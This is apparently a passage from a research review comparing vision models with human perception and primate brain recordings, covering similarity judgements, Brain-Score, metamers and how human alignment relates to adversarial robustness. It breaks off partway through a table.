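In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Geirhos data after sorting the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. Models trained on images and text agreed with people most consistently across difficulty levels. The ranking of convolutional networks and vision transformers reversed between moderate and severe distortions, but the paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about which ranked higher at each level. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

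### The parts of the picture that matter

A model can make human-like mistakes while using different evidence than people do. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared gradient maps from 84 models with ClickMe's human maps. They scored each model by the correlation between its maps and the human maps, as a percentage of the 0.66 correlation between maps from two halves of the human participants.

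The best score was 38%, for a convolutional network, DenseNet121. Scores fell among models more accurate than DenseNet121. ConvNeXt, the most accurate model tested (85.8%), scored 22%. BagNet33, which classifies pictures from small patches and has 63% accuracy, got the same score. About half of the models did no better than a single map made by averaging all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

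The researchers found a similar decline with Clicktionary, a smaller set of human maps for 200 images. In a third test, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its most important pixels visible. The researchers compared how quickly human and model accuracy rose as more pixels were visible, and again found that the more accurate models were less human-like.

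BagNet33 came closest to people in the third test, although its 22% on ClickMe looks only average and it cannot combine distant parts of a picture into a whole shape. That is a reason to be careful about calling the winner of any one test human-like. The Pareto frontier emphasised in the plots also slopes downwards by construction, as does the one in the 2018 robustness survey by Su's team. Linsley's survey provides better support for the trend, since attacks overlapped less with ClickMe maps as accuracy rose. That survey isn't fully independent, because the two teams share members and use the same human data.

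Fel and colleagues suggest that recent models may gain accuracy from shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that tend to appear with certain objects. Networks they trained to use human-like features were both more accurate and closer to the human maps, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

### Which pictures look alike

Similarity judgements can concern fine visual detail or meaning. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, studied visual detail, using 722 networks and BAPPS, a dataset of about 161,000 image patches. In each trial, a person sees a patch from a photograph and two distorted copies, and picks the copy closer to the original. The model's choice is the copy that produces internal activations closer to those the original produces.

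A model's score on each trial is the percentage of people who made the same choice. If four out of five people pick the left copy, a model scores 80 for picking it and 20 for picking the other. The model's perceptual score is its average over all trials. An untrained network scores 64.3 and people score 73.9, so the useful range is only 9.6 points.

As ImageNet accuracy rises, the perceptual score first rises and then falls. The best scores come from networks with only 20% to 40% accuracy. All the networks used 64-by-64-pixel images, which generally lowers accuracy. Past the peak, the correlation between accuracy and perceptual score among standard networks was −0.84, but the drop is modest. ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy, scored 68.5, and EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3%, scored 67.2.

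The same thing happens within a single network as it trains. ResNet-50's score reached 69.7 in the first few passes through the training data, then fell to 68.2 by the end, while its accuracy kept improving. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different networks, because the architecture and the images stay the same.

Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for this pattern, but its cause is still unknown. The pattern remained when they compared whole images instead of matching positions, and low-scoring networks were neither less sensitive to distortion nor more dependent on fine detail. Training on fewer categories narrowed the gap between a six-layer and a 200-layer ResNet but didn't close it.

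*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found only a weak correlation (0.099) between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people about similarity of meaning, across dozens of pretrained networks. It compared the networks with 1.46 million choices by 5,301 people, who picked the odd one out of three objects, drawn from 1,854 kinds. People disagree so often that no model could match more than about 67% of the choices, and guessing would match 33%.

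The odd-one-out format did not cause the weak correlation. ImageNet accuracy predicted performance well when the researchers built triplets from CIFAR-100's broad categories, so that each had a correct answer. Reweighting each network's features to fit human choices raised the correlation only to 0.222 when tested on new objects. The correlation was also weak in two other datasets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

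The training objective and data affected agreement with people much more than model size or architecture did. ResNet-50s trained with different loss functions differed substantially in agreement, while different architectures trained with the same loss scored about the same despite large differences in accuracy. After reweighting, models trained on image-text pairs or on JFT-3B, Google's very large private photo collection, matched between 60% and 61.5% of human choices, more than the ImageNet models did. But agreement varied little across image-text datasets of 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so variety probably matters more than quantity.

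### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A later study helps to explain why more accurate models don't necessarily agree more with people's similarity judgements. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected a new odd-one-out dataset called Levels, which has three kinds of triplet. The three objects come from three very different categories, from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. Choosing the odd one out in the last kind, the class-boundary triplets, is closest to what a classifier learns to do.

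| Triplet | Before fine-tuning | Human ceiling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | 89% | up to 93% |

Before fine-tuning, supervised classifiers were near the ceiling on class boundaries, yet one, ViT-B, matched only 36% of human choices on very different categories, barely better than guessing. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as background colour and texture. A classifier can label all three correctly without representing that foxes and cats have more in common, so ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure whether it has learned this. Gemini 2.0 Flash and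 Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models that handle text and images, did about as well as the stronger vision models or slightly better.

The last column shows the effect of AligNet. The researchers first adjusted one large model to predict the human odd-one-out choices. They used it to generate millions of simulated choices for ImageNet pictures, then fine-tuned other models on those choices. Some results exceed the human ceiling because the target was the majority answer, and a model can predict that better than one person's answer predicts another's.

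Fine-tuning a model on human similarity judgements can also improve its accuracy on other tasks, even though greater accuracy does little to increase agreement with those judgements. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons when models had to learn each new category from one labelled picture. On the hard but unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A, it rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

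### Brain recordings and scale

The results for brain recordings are more positive, but the benefit shrinks as models improve. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, with datasets ranging from one picture per category to all of ImageNet. They scored the networks on macaque recordings and on whether they confused the same objects as primates do. With C for training compute, in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves are

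behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

As compute grows, the neural score levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural score keeps approaching a perfect 1, though halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute. The apparent conflict with Muttenthaler's finding that size doesn't matter may come from the range of models. Many of Gokce and Schrimpf's networks were tiny or had seen very few pictures, and almost any extra training helps such networks. The two studies also measured different behaviour. Gokce and Schrimpf found that data helped more than parameters, which fits Muttenthaler's result.

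Studies that compare brain scores with accuracy directly also find a positive relation. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between brain scores and ImageNet accuracy across vision models. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), the match to brain recordings rises with accuracy, quickly at first and then more slowly, and it still rises among models with at least 40% accuracy. But the relation does not hold in every dataset. A 2023 study by Linsley and others found that more accurate ImageNet models were worse at predicting activity in IT, the last of the four macaque areas.

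### What an average of these measures means

A model's overall "human-likeness" depends on which measures go into it, because different measures give such different results. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared 69 measures across 80 models and found that the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. In a smaller comparison of 42 models, agreement with human feature maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure. Odd-one-out agreement, a behavioural measure, correlated more with scores for V1, an early visual area, than with other behavioural scores. Noise in the individual measures would also weaken these correlations, so the low average doesn't prove that the measures capture unrelated abilities.

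Brain-Score's overall ranking averages a neural and a behavioural score. The behavioural scores vary much more between models, so they largely determine the ranking. Suppose model A scores 0.60 on behaviour and 0.35 on neural data, and model B scores 0.35 and 0.45. A has the higher average, 0.475 against 0.40, even though B's lead on neural data is large given how little those scores vary. Ahlert and colleagues found that behavioural scores explained 95% of the variance in the overall score and neural scores only 33%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two scores are correlated. The top two models overall ranked 71st and 75th on neural data.

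The ranking of models depends on how their scores are averaged. Rescaling the scores to have equal spread produced a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the original, but averaging each model's rank on the individual measures lowered the correlation to 0.47. Ahlert and colleagues warn that the choice of averaging method could greatly change the result when researchers correlate brain-likeness with another property, such as robustness.

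## Are models that agree more with people harder to fool?

Two large surveys found weak links between a model's agreement with people and its robustness to adversarial examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that models whose similarity judgements resemble people's do somewhat better on natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs. Hoak and colleagues used crafted attacks instead, and found that average scores for agreement with people or with brain recordings explained less than a tenth of the variation in robust accuracy.

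### Similarity judgements and natural adversarial examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths took 491 networks from a public library, PyTorch Image Models, and compared them with more than 425,000 judgements by 1,200 people about how similar two pictures are. The pictures came from six datasets. For each network, the researchers calculated three alignment scores and averaged each over the datasets:

- the Pearson score correlates the network's similarity for each pair of pictures with the human rating;
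- the Spearman score does the same using only the rank order of the pairs;
- the triplet score is the share of questions of the form "is A more like B or C?" on which the network and people agree.

The Spearman and triplet scores are almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.992. The Pearson score differs more, with a correlation of 0.824 with the triplet score. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet-A for the five most aligned networks, the five closest to the average and the five least aligned.

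| Alignment score | Highest five | Middle five | Lowest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Spearman | 46.8% | 12.3% | 21.8% |
| Triplet | 44.6% | 18.4% | 30.0% |

On every score, the most aligned networks do best and the middle ones do worst. But each row covers only 15 of the 491 networks, and the scores aren't corrected for accuracy on ImageNet. Across all 491 networks, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.81 with ImageNet-A accuracy, so it accounts for about two thirds of the variation on ImageNet-A. Alignment also has a weak U-shaped relation with ImageNet accuracy, so the middle group may do badly mainly because its networks are less accurate.

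A single family of models may account for the lowest group's score. All the BEiT models in the survey, which are accurate transformers that learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, had very low alignment. If they make up most of the lowest five, the 30.9% reflects traits of BEiT more than the effect of low alignment in general.

The way ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen could also have lowered the middle group's scores, because it penalises any network that resembles the classifiers used to choose them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths noticed a similar effect in ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the ImageNet validation set. Its creators used older models with middling alignment to decide which pictures needed new labels, and networks with middling alignment gained the most from the relabelling.

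### Why the relation could be U-shaped

Sucholutsky and Griffiths expected a U-shape because of a theoretical argument about few-shot learning (learning a new category from a handful of examples). They imagine a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob, who both know the same n objects but may disagree about which ones are alike. Alice sees a new object that Bob can't see, and she can only answer questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the truck?" If Alice and Bob agree about all similarities, Bob needs roughly d · log n answers to place the new object among the others, where d is the number of dimensions along which objects differ.

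Now suppose they disagree on a share ε of such questions. (The symbol here has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) To Bob, each of Alice's answers then has a probability ε of being wrong, as if it had arrived over a noisy telephone line. Information theory gives the useful content of each answer, in bits:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With no disagreement (ε = 0), each answer carries one full bit. At ε = 0.1 it carries 0.53 bits, so Bob needs almost twice as many answers. At ε = 0.4 it carries 0.03 bits, and he needs about 34 times as many. At ε = 0.5 it carries no information. At ε = 0.9 it carries 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that his teacher nearly always disagrees with him can reverse her answers. Students therefore learn fastest when they agree with the teacher very often or very rarely.

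The argument assumes that disagreement is random and independent from one question to the next. But real networks disagree with people in systematic ways, for example by grouping pictures with similar backgrounds. The theory also predicts that the bottom of the U is at 50% agreement, whereas in the experiments it is at the average alignment of the networks tested. The two match only if that average is 50%, the level expected by chance.

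For adversarial examples, Sucholutsky and Griffiths predict in their appendix that more alignment should always mean more robustness, rather than a U-shape. They define an adversarial example as the object whose similarities Alice and Bob disagree about most, and prove that this worst-case disagreement grows, on average, as ε grows. Reversing the answers doesn't help Bob, because the measure counts his raw disagreements. They add that some of the U-shape may return when researchers score robustness by classification errors, as they do with ImageNet-A. The theorem doesn't limit how much an attacker can change the input, so it doesn't cover attacks that make a small change to a photograph.

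### What the squared scores leave open

The correlations in the published paper test for the U-shape. Sucholutsky and Griffiths standardised each alignment score and squared it:

z² = ((alignment − mean) / standard deviation)²

Suppose the mean alignment is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Networks with alignments of 0.6 and 0.2 both get a z² of 4, and a network with an alignment of 0.4 gets zero. A positive correlation between z² and accuracy means networks far from the average alignment, in either direction, tend to be more accurate.

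With ImageNet accuracy held constant, the correlation between z² and accuracy on ImageNet-A ranged from 0.11 to 0.24, depending on the alignment score and on whether the correct answer had to be the network's first choice or only in its top five. These correlations explain between 1% and 6% of the remaining variation. They would be positive even if only the least aligned networks did well, so they can't show that agreeing more with people makes a network more robust.

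An earlier version of the paper includes partial correlations for the unsquared scores, which do help answer that question. They range from 0.20 to 0.36 on ImageNet-A, so more aligned networks tend to be more accurate on these photographs than their ImageNet accuracy predicts. Alignment explains at most 13% of the variation that remains after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the correlations are all higher for the unsquared scores than for the squared ones, which fits the appendix's prediction of a steady rise. On paintings and sketches of the ImageNet categories, they are higher for the squared scores.

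Differences in training data could explain part of this link. The paper describes all 491 networks as pretrained on standard ImageNet, but its list includes some trained on far more images, such as Noisy Student and several that were first trained on ImageNet-21k. Extra data may improve both alignment and performance on unusual photographs more than it improves ImageNet accuracy. If so, controlling for ImageNet accuracy would not remove the effect of the extra data.

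The closest study to a replication is *Alignment between Brains and AI*, which compared 594 vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Similarity to the scans correlated at 0.46 with ImageNet-A accuracy and at 0.53 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but the study did not control for either accuracy. If the two accuracies correlate at 0.81, as they did in Sucholutsky and Griffiths's study, the correlation between brain similarity and ImageNet-A accuracy would be only about 0.06 after controlling for ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

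### Brain-Score and crafted attacks

Hoak and colleagues started with the 434 models that had published Brain-Score results, of which 240 were available to download. They removed those that did not fit ImageNet's 1,000 categories or that masked their gradients, including seven VOneNets, whose first stage imitates the brain area V1. That left 144 models, mostly convolutional networks, with some transformers and hybrids. Some of the 144 were adversarially trained.

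The team measured each model's robust accuracy by attacking it with AutoAttack at three small ℓ∞ budgets. They then averaged each model's scores within the neural, behavioural and engineering groups of Brain-Score benchmarks. For each group, they fitted a straight line relating the average score to robust accuracy. The table shows how much of the variance in robust accuracy each line explains.

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
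|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The 9.4% for neural scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and the 5.7% for behavioural scores to about 0.24. At the largest budget, none of the three relations is statistically significant.

The engineering scores predict robust accuracy best at the two smaller budgets, but they mostly measure performance, not agreement with people. Their link with robustness is also partly automatic, because a tiny budget leaves many correct answers intact and so keeps a model's robust accuracy fairly close to its clean accuracy. Hoak and colleagues did not hold clean accuracy constant, so differences in clean accuracy may also explain some of the 9.4% and the 5.7%.

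As the budget grows, ordinarily trained models approach zero robust accuracy, and most of the remaining variation is between them and the adversarially trained ones. This probably weakens the links at larger budgets, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so the most robust models may have unremarkable scores on many of the benchmarks.

The choice of models also matters. In a preprint with 118 models, Hoak and colleagues had found stronger relations. Neural scores explained up to 13% of the variance, behavioural scores 7.1% and engineering scores 27%.

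### Texture, shape and single benchmarks

An average can hide benchmarks that predict robustness well, so the team also correlated each of the 105 benchmarks with robust accuracy. Every group had both positive and negative correlations. Their chart's colour scale runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, which suggests that no single benchmark explains more than about 16% of the variation in how models rank.

Among the neural benchmarks, those for the later visual areas V4 and IT had the strongest correlations at the smaller budgets. At the largest budget, the strongest correlation was for a benchmark of how V2 neurons respond to natural-looking textures. Benchmarks that use brain scans instead of neuron recordings tended to have the most negative correlations.

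Among the behavioural benchmarks, two groups stood out for their positive correlation with robust accuracy at the smallest budget. Both test how well networks recognise objects in silhouettes or similar images when the overall shape is disrupted, for example by cutting a silhouette into pieces and rearranging them. This makes the objects much harder for people to recognise but affects many networks less. A network scores well if its accuracy falls as people's does, so the positive correlation suggests that the more robust networks depend more on the arrangement of an object's parts. At larger budgets, many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy.

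Nearly all the engineering benchmarks correlated positively with robustness at the smallest budget. The correlations that remained strongest at the largest budget were for benchmarks that use cue-conflict images and give models credit for naming the shape rather than the texture. Brain-Score classes these as engineering benchmarks, although preferring shape also makes a model more like people.

Hoak and colleagues conclude that more robust models rely more on shape and process texture in a more human-like way. Their preprint cited many of the same benchmarks but linked robustness to a preference for texture over shape. The published conclusion fits the results better, because the V2 benchmark tests whether a model's activations predict a monkey's neural responses to textures, and a model can do well on it without classifying objects by their texture. The cue-conflict tests directly measure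 whether a model classifies by shape or texture, and on those the more robust models lean towards shape.

It is less clear that relying on shape makes a model robust. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. Earlier work had linked adversarial training to a higher shape bias, so a collection that mixes adversarially trained and ordinary models can show a correlation between shape bias and robustness even if shape bias itself doesn't affect robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper often found unrelated trends in the two kinds of model, and no single human-like bias predicted performance across all their tests. With 105 benchmarks and three budgets, some correlations will also look meaningful by chance.

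### The cluster of robust models

Hoak and colleagues then compared the models' scores on all the benchmarks together using t-SNE, which plots each model as a point on a flat map and tries to keep models with similar scores close together. The models with high robust accuracy at the smallest budget formed one tight cluster, while many of the less robust ones were scattered across the map. The team concluded that a model can be vulnerable in many ways, but that robustness goes with a specific pattern of alignment, which developers could aim for in training.

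Another explanation is that the robust models resemble one another because they share a training method. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine adversarially trained ImageNet models from RobustBench. Models with similar adversarial training were very similar to one another (0.69 on average) despite having different architectures, and much less similar to models trained without it. But the adversarially trained models were no more similar to recordings from brain areas V4 and IT than ordinary models were.

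The map also includes the engineering scores, so models may lie close together because they have similar accuracy on distorted pictures. A map made from the neural and behavioural scores alone, with the adversarially trained models marked, would test the team's conclusion better.

### Why the two surveys differ

The surveys tested robustness in very different ways. ImageNet-A contains the same photographs for every model, whereas AutoAttack searches for each model's weak points and can find them even in a model that handles unusual photographs well. Similarity judgements about clean pictures can show whether a model groups a fox with a cat, and that grouping may help it recognise a fox in an odd setting. But these judgements give little information about how the model reacts to faint pixel patterns that no photograph contains.

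Gavrikov and Keuper tested their 48 networks on both ImageNet-A and crafted attacks made with PGD. Accuracy on most of their benchmarks was correlated, but accuracy under PGD was unrelated to accuracy on most of the others. Accuracy on ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence of robustness to crafted attacks.

A human-like trait can go with better results on one test and worse results on the other. People strongly prefer shape to texture, with a shape bias of 0.96. In Hoak's survey, models that prefer shape tended to withstand crafted attacks better. But Gavrikov and Keuper found clear improvements on ImageNet-A only among models with a strong preference for texture, the best of which had a shape bias of 0.17. A preference for texture wasn't enough, however, because the model with the lowest shape bias, 0.13, was 10.4% less accurate on ImageNet-A.

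The two surveys also measured agreement with people differently. Sucholutsky and Griffiths used only similarity judgements. Hoak's benchmarks include very few similarity judgements and many tests of error consistency, distorted shapes and neural responses. As Ahlert and colleagues found, such measures barely agree with one another, so a model near the top of one survey's alignment ranking could be in the middle of the other's.

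Despite these differences, both surveys found weak links. In one, alignment explains at most 13% of the remaining variation in ImageNet-A accuracy. In the other, average neural or behavioural scores explain at most 9.4% of the variation in robust accuracy. Neither team ran the other's robustness test. A more direct comparison would test the same networks on similarity judgements and against AutoAttack, using perturbations small enough that the networks' robust accuracies differ, while holding clean accuracy constant.

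### Surveys from 2026

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a much clearer link using a different idea of human agreement. They asked how varied the images are that a network confidently accepts as, say, a cat. To collect such images, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90%. They then estimated how many dimensions the images spread over, using the participation ratio:

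dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. Three directions with equal variance give a dimension of 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the dimension is about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single category have a dimension of about 10. The images that an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 accepts as members of a category have a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples, because if the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, a photograph of a dog will always be close to it. Using a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid, they calculated that the squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises to its maximum.

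Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy rose as this dimension fell. The most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250, far above that of real photographs. Most of the images the networks accepted looked like noise to people. However, some of the images that a network with 71% robust accuracy accepted as horses, dogs and deer were recognisable. These three categories had the lowest dimensions.

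This comparison relies on an assumption about people, because the team measured only the variety of real photographs. People would also accept drawings and grainy pictures as a cat. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability above 95%, but robust networks give them only 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore selects images that a robust network classifies with unusually high confidence, which could make that network's region look smaller.

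Reznik and colleagues compared their 17 robust ImageNet models with people's choices on 1,008 controversial stimuli made with other robust models. The models matched between 60.7% and 73.2% of individual people's choices. Agreement with people had no significant correlation with accuracy under PGD, clean accuracy or model size. The six correlations, calculated using two measures of agreement, ranged from −0.31 to 0.15.

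All 17 models were highly robust, so comparing them shows little about how robust models differ from ordinary ones. The sample is also small enough that a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, even if it is the only one tested.

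## Do models trained for robustness judge images as people do?

Comparing versions of one network trained with and without adversarial examples removes many of the other differences that make surveys of different networks hard to interpret. Most such comparisons find that adversarial training makes a network's judgements more like people's, although they still differ greatly and some tests find that the training makes them less alike.

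### Metamers

Two images are metamers for a model if their pixels differ but they produce almost the same activations at some stage of the network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used such images to test whether models and people ignore the same differences between pictures. The procedure has four steps:

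1. Give the network a photograph and record its activations at one stage.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Adjust the new image by gradient descent, leaving the network alone, until its activations at that stage match the photograph's.
4. Ask people which of 16 categories the new image belongs to.

Once the activations match at one stage, they match at every later stage, so the model gives the new image the same label as the photograph. If the model is insensitive only to differences that people also ignore, people should still recognise the object in the new image.

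People mostly couldn't recognise the images from ten standard networks. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance by the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. Results were about as poor for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on repainted pictures, a method that makes them rely less on texture.

People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those of standard networks with the same architectures. Training on random changes of the same size had no such effect, so extra noise in training doesn't explain the result. Feather and colleagues found similar results for networks that recognise spoken words. But for every network they tested, people still found the late-stage metamers much harder to recognise than natural images or sounds.

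More robustness did not reliably bring more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models the two had a correlation of 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between the adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models the correlation was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. (With 25 models it would have to reach about 0.40, so a modest link is still possible.)

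Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One filters out fine detail before each step that shrinks the image, and the other begins with a stage modelled on the brain area V1. The two networks withstood attacks about equally well, but people recognised the first network's metamers far more often. The researchers concluded that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

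A robust model can still fail the metamer test, because the two check opposite things. A model is robust if it gives the same label to images that look the same to people. It passes the metamer test if images that are the same to the model also look like the same kind of object to people. For example, faint changes to an image would rarely change the label from a classifier that answers "frog" whenever a picture is mostly green, but that classifier would fail the metamer test because it would also label a green wall "frog".

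The team also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. This suggests that each ordinary network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore, and that adversarial training makes a network ignore fewer of these differences.

### Changing what people report

If a robust model has learned features that people use, changes that alter its answers should alter people's answers too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), using four versions of ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and three trained against attacks with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used PGD to change the pixels of animal photographs so that one network's answer would move away from the right category or towards a particular wrong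 one. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

The most important results are for an ℓ2 budget of 30, ten times the common test budget. This is equivalent to shifting every value in the image by about 20/255. It is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, and people can still recognise objects under random noise of this size.

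Changes designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the changes were designed with the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the changes aimed at a particular wrong category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph from that category, within the same budget, did not have this effect.

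People were still harder to mislead than the networks. The change had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second network trained in the same way. More robustness training did not always make the changes more effective, since those produced by the network trained at a budget of 3 worked better than those from the networks trained at 1 or 10.

These results are good evidence that robust networks and people use some of the same features, even when the changes to an image are much larger than those used in training. They are weaker evidence of how often the two agree. In the targeted experiment, people gave an answer other than the target 40% of the time, although the network that guided the changes presumably classified nearly all of those pictures as the target.

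### Similarity judgements

Adversarial training can also improve models' agreement with people about which images look alike. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, before and after adversarial fine-tuning. In each trial, the model picked which of two images was more similar to a third, and its answer was correct if it matched the one people had chosen.

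They used BAPPS (the distorted patches from Kumar's study) and NIGHTS, which contains larger, computer-generated pictures that differ in features such as pose, colour, shape and the number of objects. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after fine-tuning with FARE, without any training on human judgements.

| Model | NIGHTS, before → after | BAPPS, before → after |
|---|---|---|
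| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2 → 90.9 | 71.5 → 74.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1 → 91.1 | 69.1 → 74.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 85.1 → 90.6 | 68.3 → 74.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7 → 87.2 | 65.6 → 73.2 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 → 90.6 | 68.2 → 74.0 |

Every model improved on both datasets. The robust versions also kept 65% to 74% accuracy on NIGHTS when an attacker could change the reference image by 4/255, while the original versions fell to about 1% or less.

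The way FARE works helps to show where the improvement comes from. It starts with a copy of the original network and trains the copy to minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖ φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ) ‖²

where φ(x) is the list of numbers with which the network represents image x. The copy has to give an attacked image nearly the same representation as the original network gives the clean one. Without an attack, this loss would be zero from the start and the network would not change. So the improvement can't come simply from further training on ImageNet pictures, and FARE uses neither labels nor human judgements. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features without much meaning, such as faint patterns that people don't notice.

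The same fine-tuning lowered CLIP's classification accuracy by almost 14 percentage points on average in the comparison by Nie's team. Agreement with people about similarity can therefore rise while clean accuracy falls. Kumar's team found a similar pattern on BAPPS, where the ordinarily trained networks that best matched human judgements were only moderately accurate classifiers.

Training on human judgements can produce some of the same improvement. After Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the ConvNeXt versions of CLIP on NIGHTS, the ordinary version scored 95.4% on that dataset and the robust version 95.3%. On BAPPS, which the fine-tuning did not use, the robust version still scored higher, at 74.9% compared with 71.2%. Neither dataset tests comparisons such as whether a fox is more like a cat than like a starfish, so these results don't show that robust models also group objects by meaning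 as people do.

### Brain recordings

The evidence from brain recordings is less consistent. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 predicted the responses of V1 neurons better than ordinary versions. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared a large set of models on several measures of robustness and generalisation. Robustness to adversarial attacks was the only measure that predicted how well a model matched neural responses to naturalistic images. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports no such advantage for V4 and IT.

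Two models can predict a neuron's responses equally well for different reasons. Suppose a neuron responds to animal outlines. In photographs, these nearly always come with fur or feathers, so a model that detects only these textures can still predict the neuron's responses. Its mistake would appear only in an image that has the outline or the texture but not both.

Using a model to design new images can expose such mistakes. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that predicted the responses of IT neurons to photographs almost equally well. For each recording site, the researchers used each network to make a series of images meant to raise the neurons' activity step by step, then showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's images changed the firing rate as intended,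 and the two networks differed greatly in how well their images controlled it.

A conference abstract in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) extends the finding to a vision transformer. For some recording channels, the intended and actual responses to the robust models' images correlated above 0.8. Those images looked more like shapes, while images from other models looked more like textures.

Prince, Wang and colleagues followed with a systematic evaluation in 2026, which Reznik and colleagues cite as showing that adversarially trained models control neurons better than non-robust ones. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, that evaluation also found that models that failed at control tended to generate images with very fine patterns, to which the neurons responded less. Some of these models could still predict which of another model's images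 would control the neurons, so they had apparently captured something about the neurons, but the images they generated relied on the wrong features.

In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) applied a similar method to hearing, using sounds on which robust and ordinary networks disagree. The robust networks predicted responses better across the entire human auditory cortex, and the team reached the same conclusion in a 2026 preprint. Feather and colleagues had earlier used ordinary natural sounds and found no significant correlation between how recognisable a hearing model's metamers were and how well it predicted brain responses. Perhaps ordinary sounds don't distinguish the models well enough to reveal one.

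### More shape, but less tolerance for low contrast

Robust networks also rely more on shape, as people do, but they become worse at recognising some kinds of altered image. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper tested several architectures on the 17 sets of altered images that Geirhos's team had used with people. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, and people. For cue-conflict images, an answer is correct if it matches the shape.

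| Images | Ordinary | Robust | People |
|---|---|---|---|
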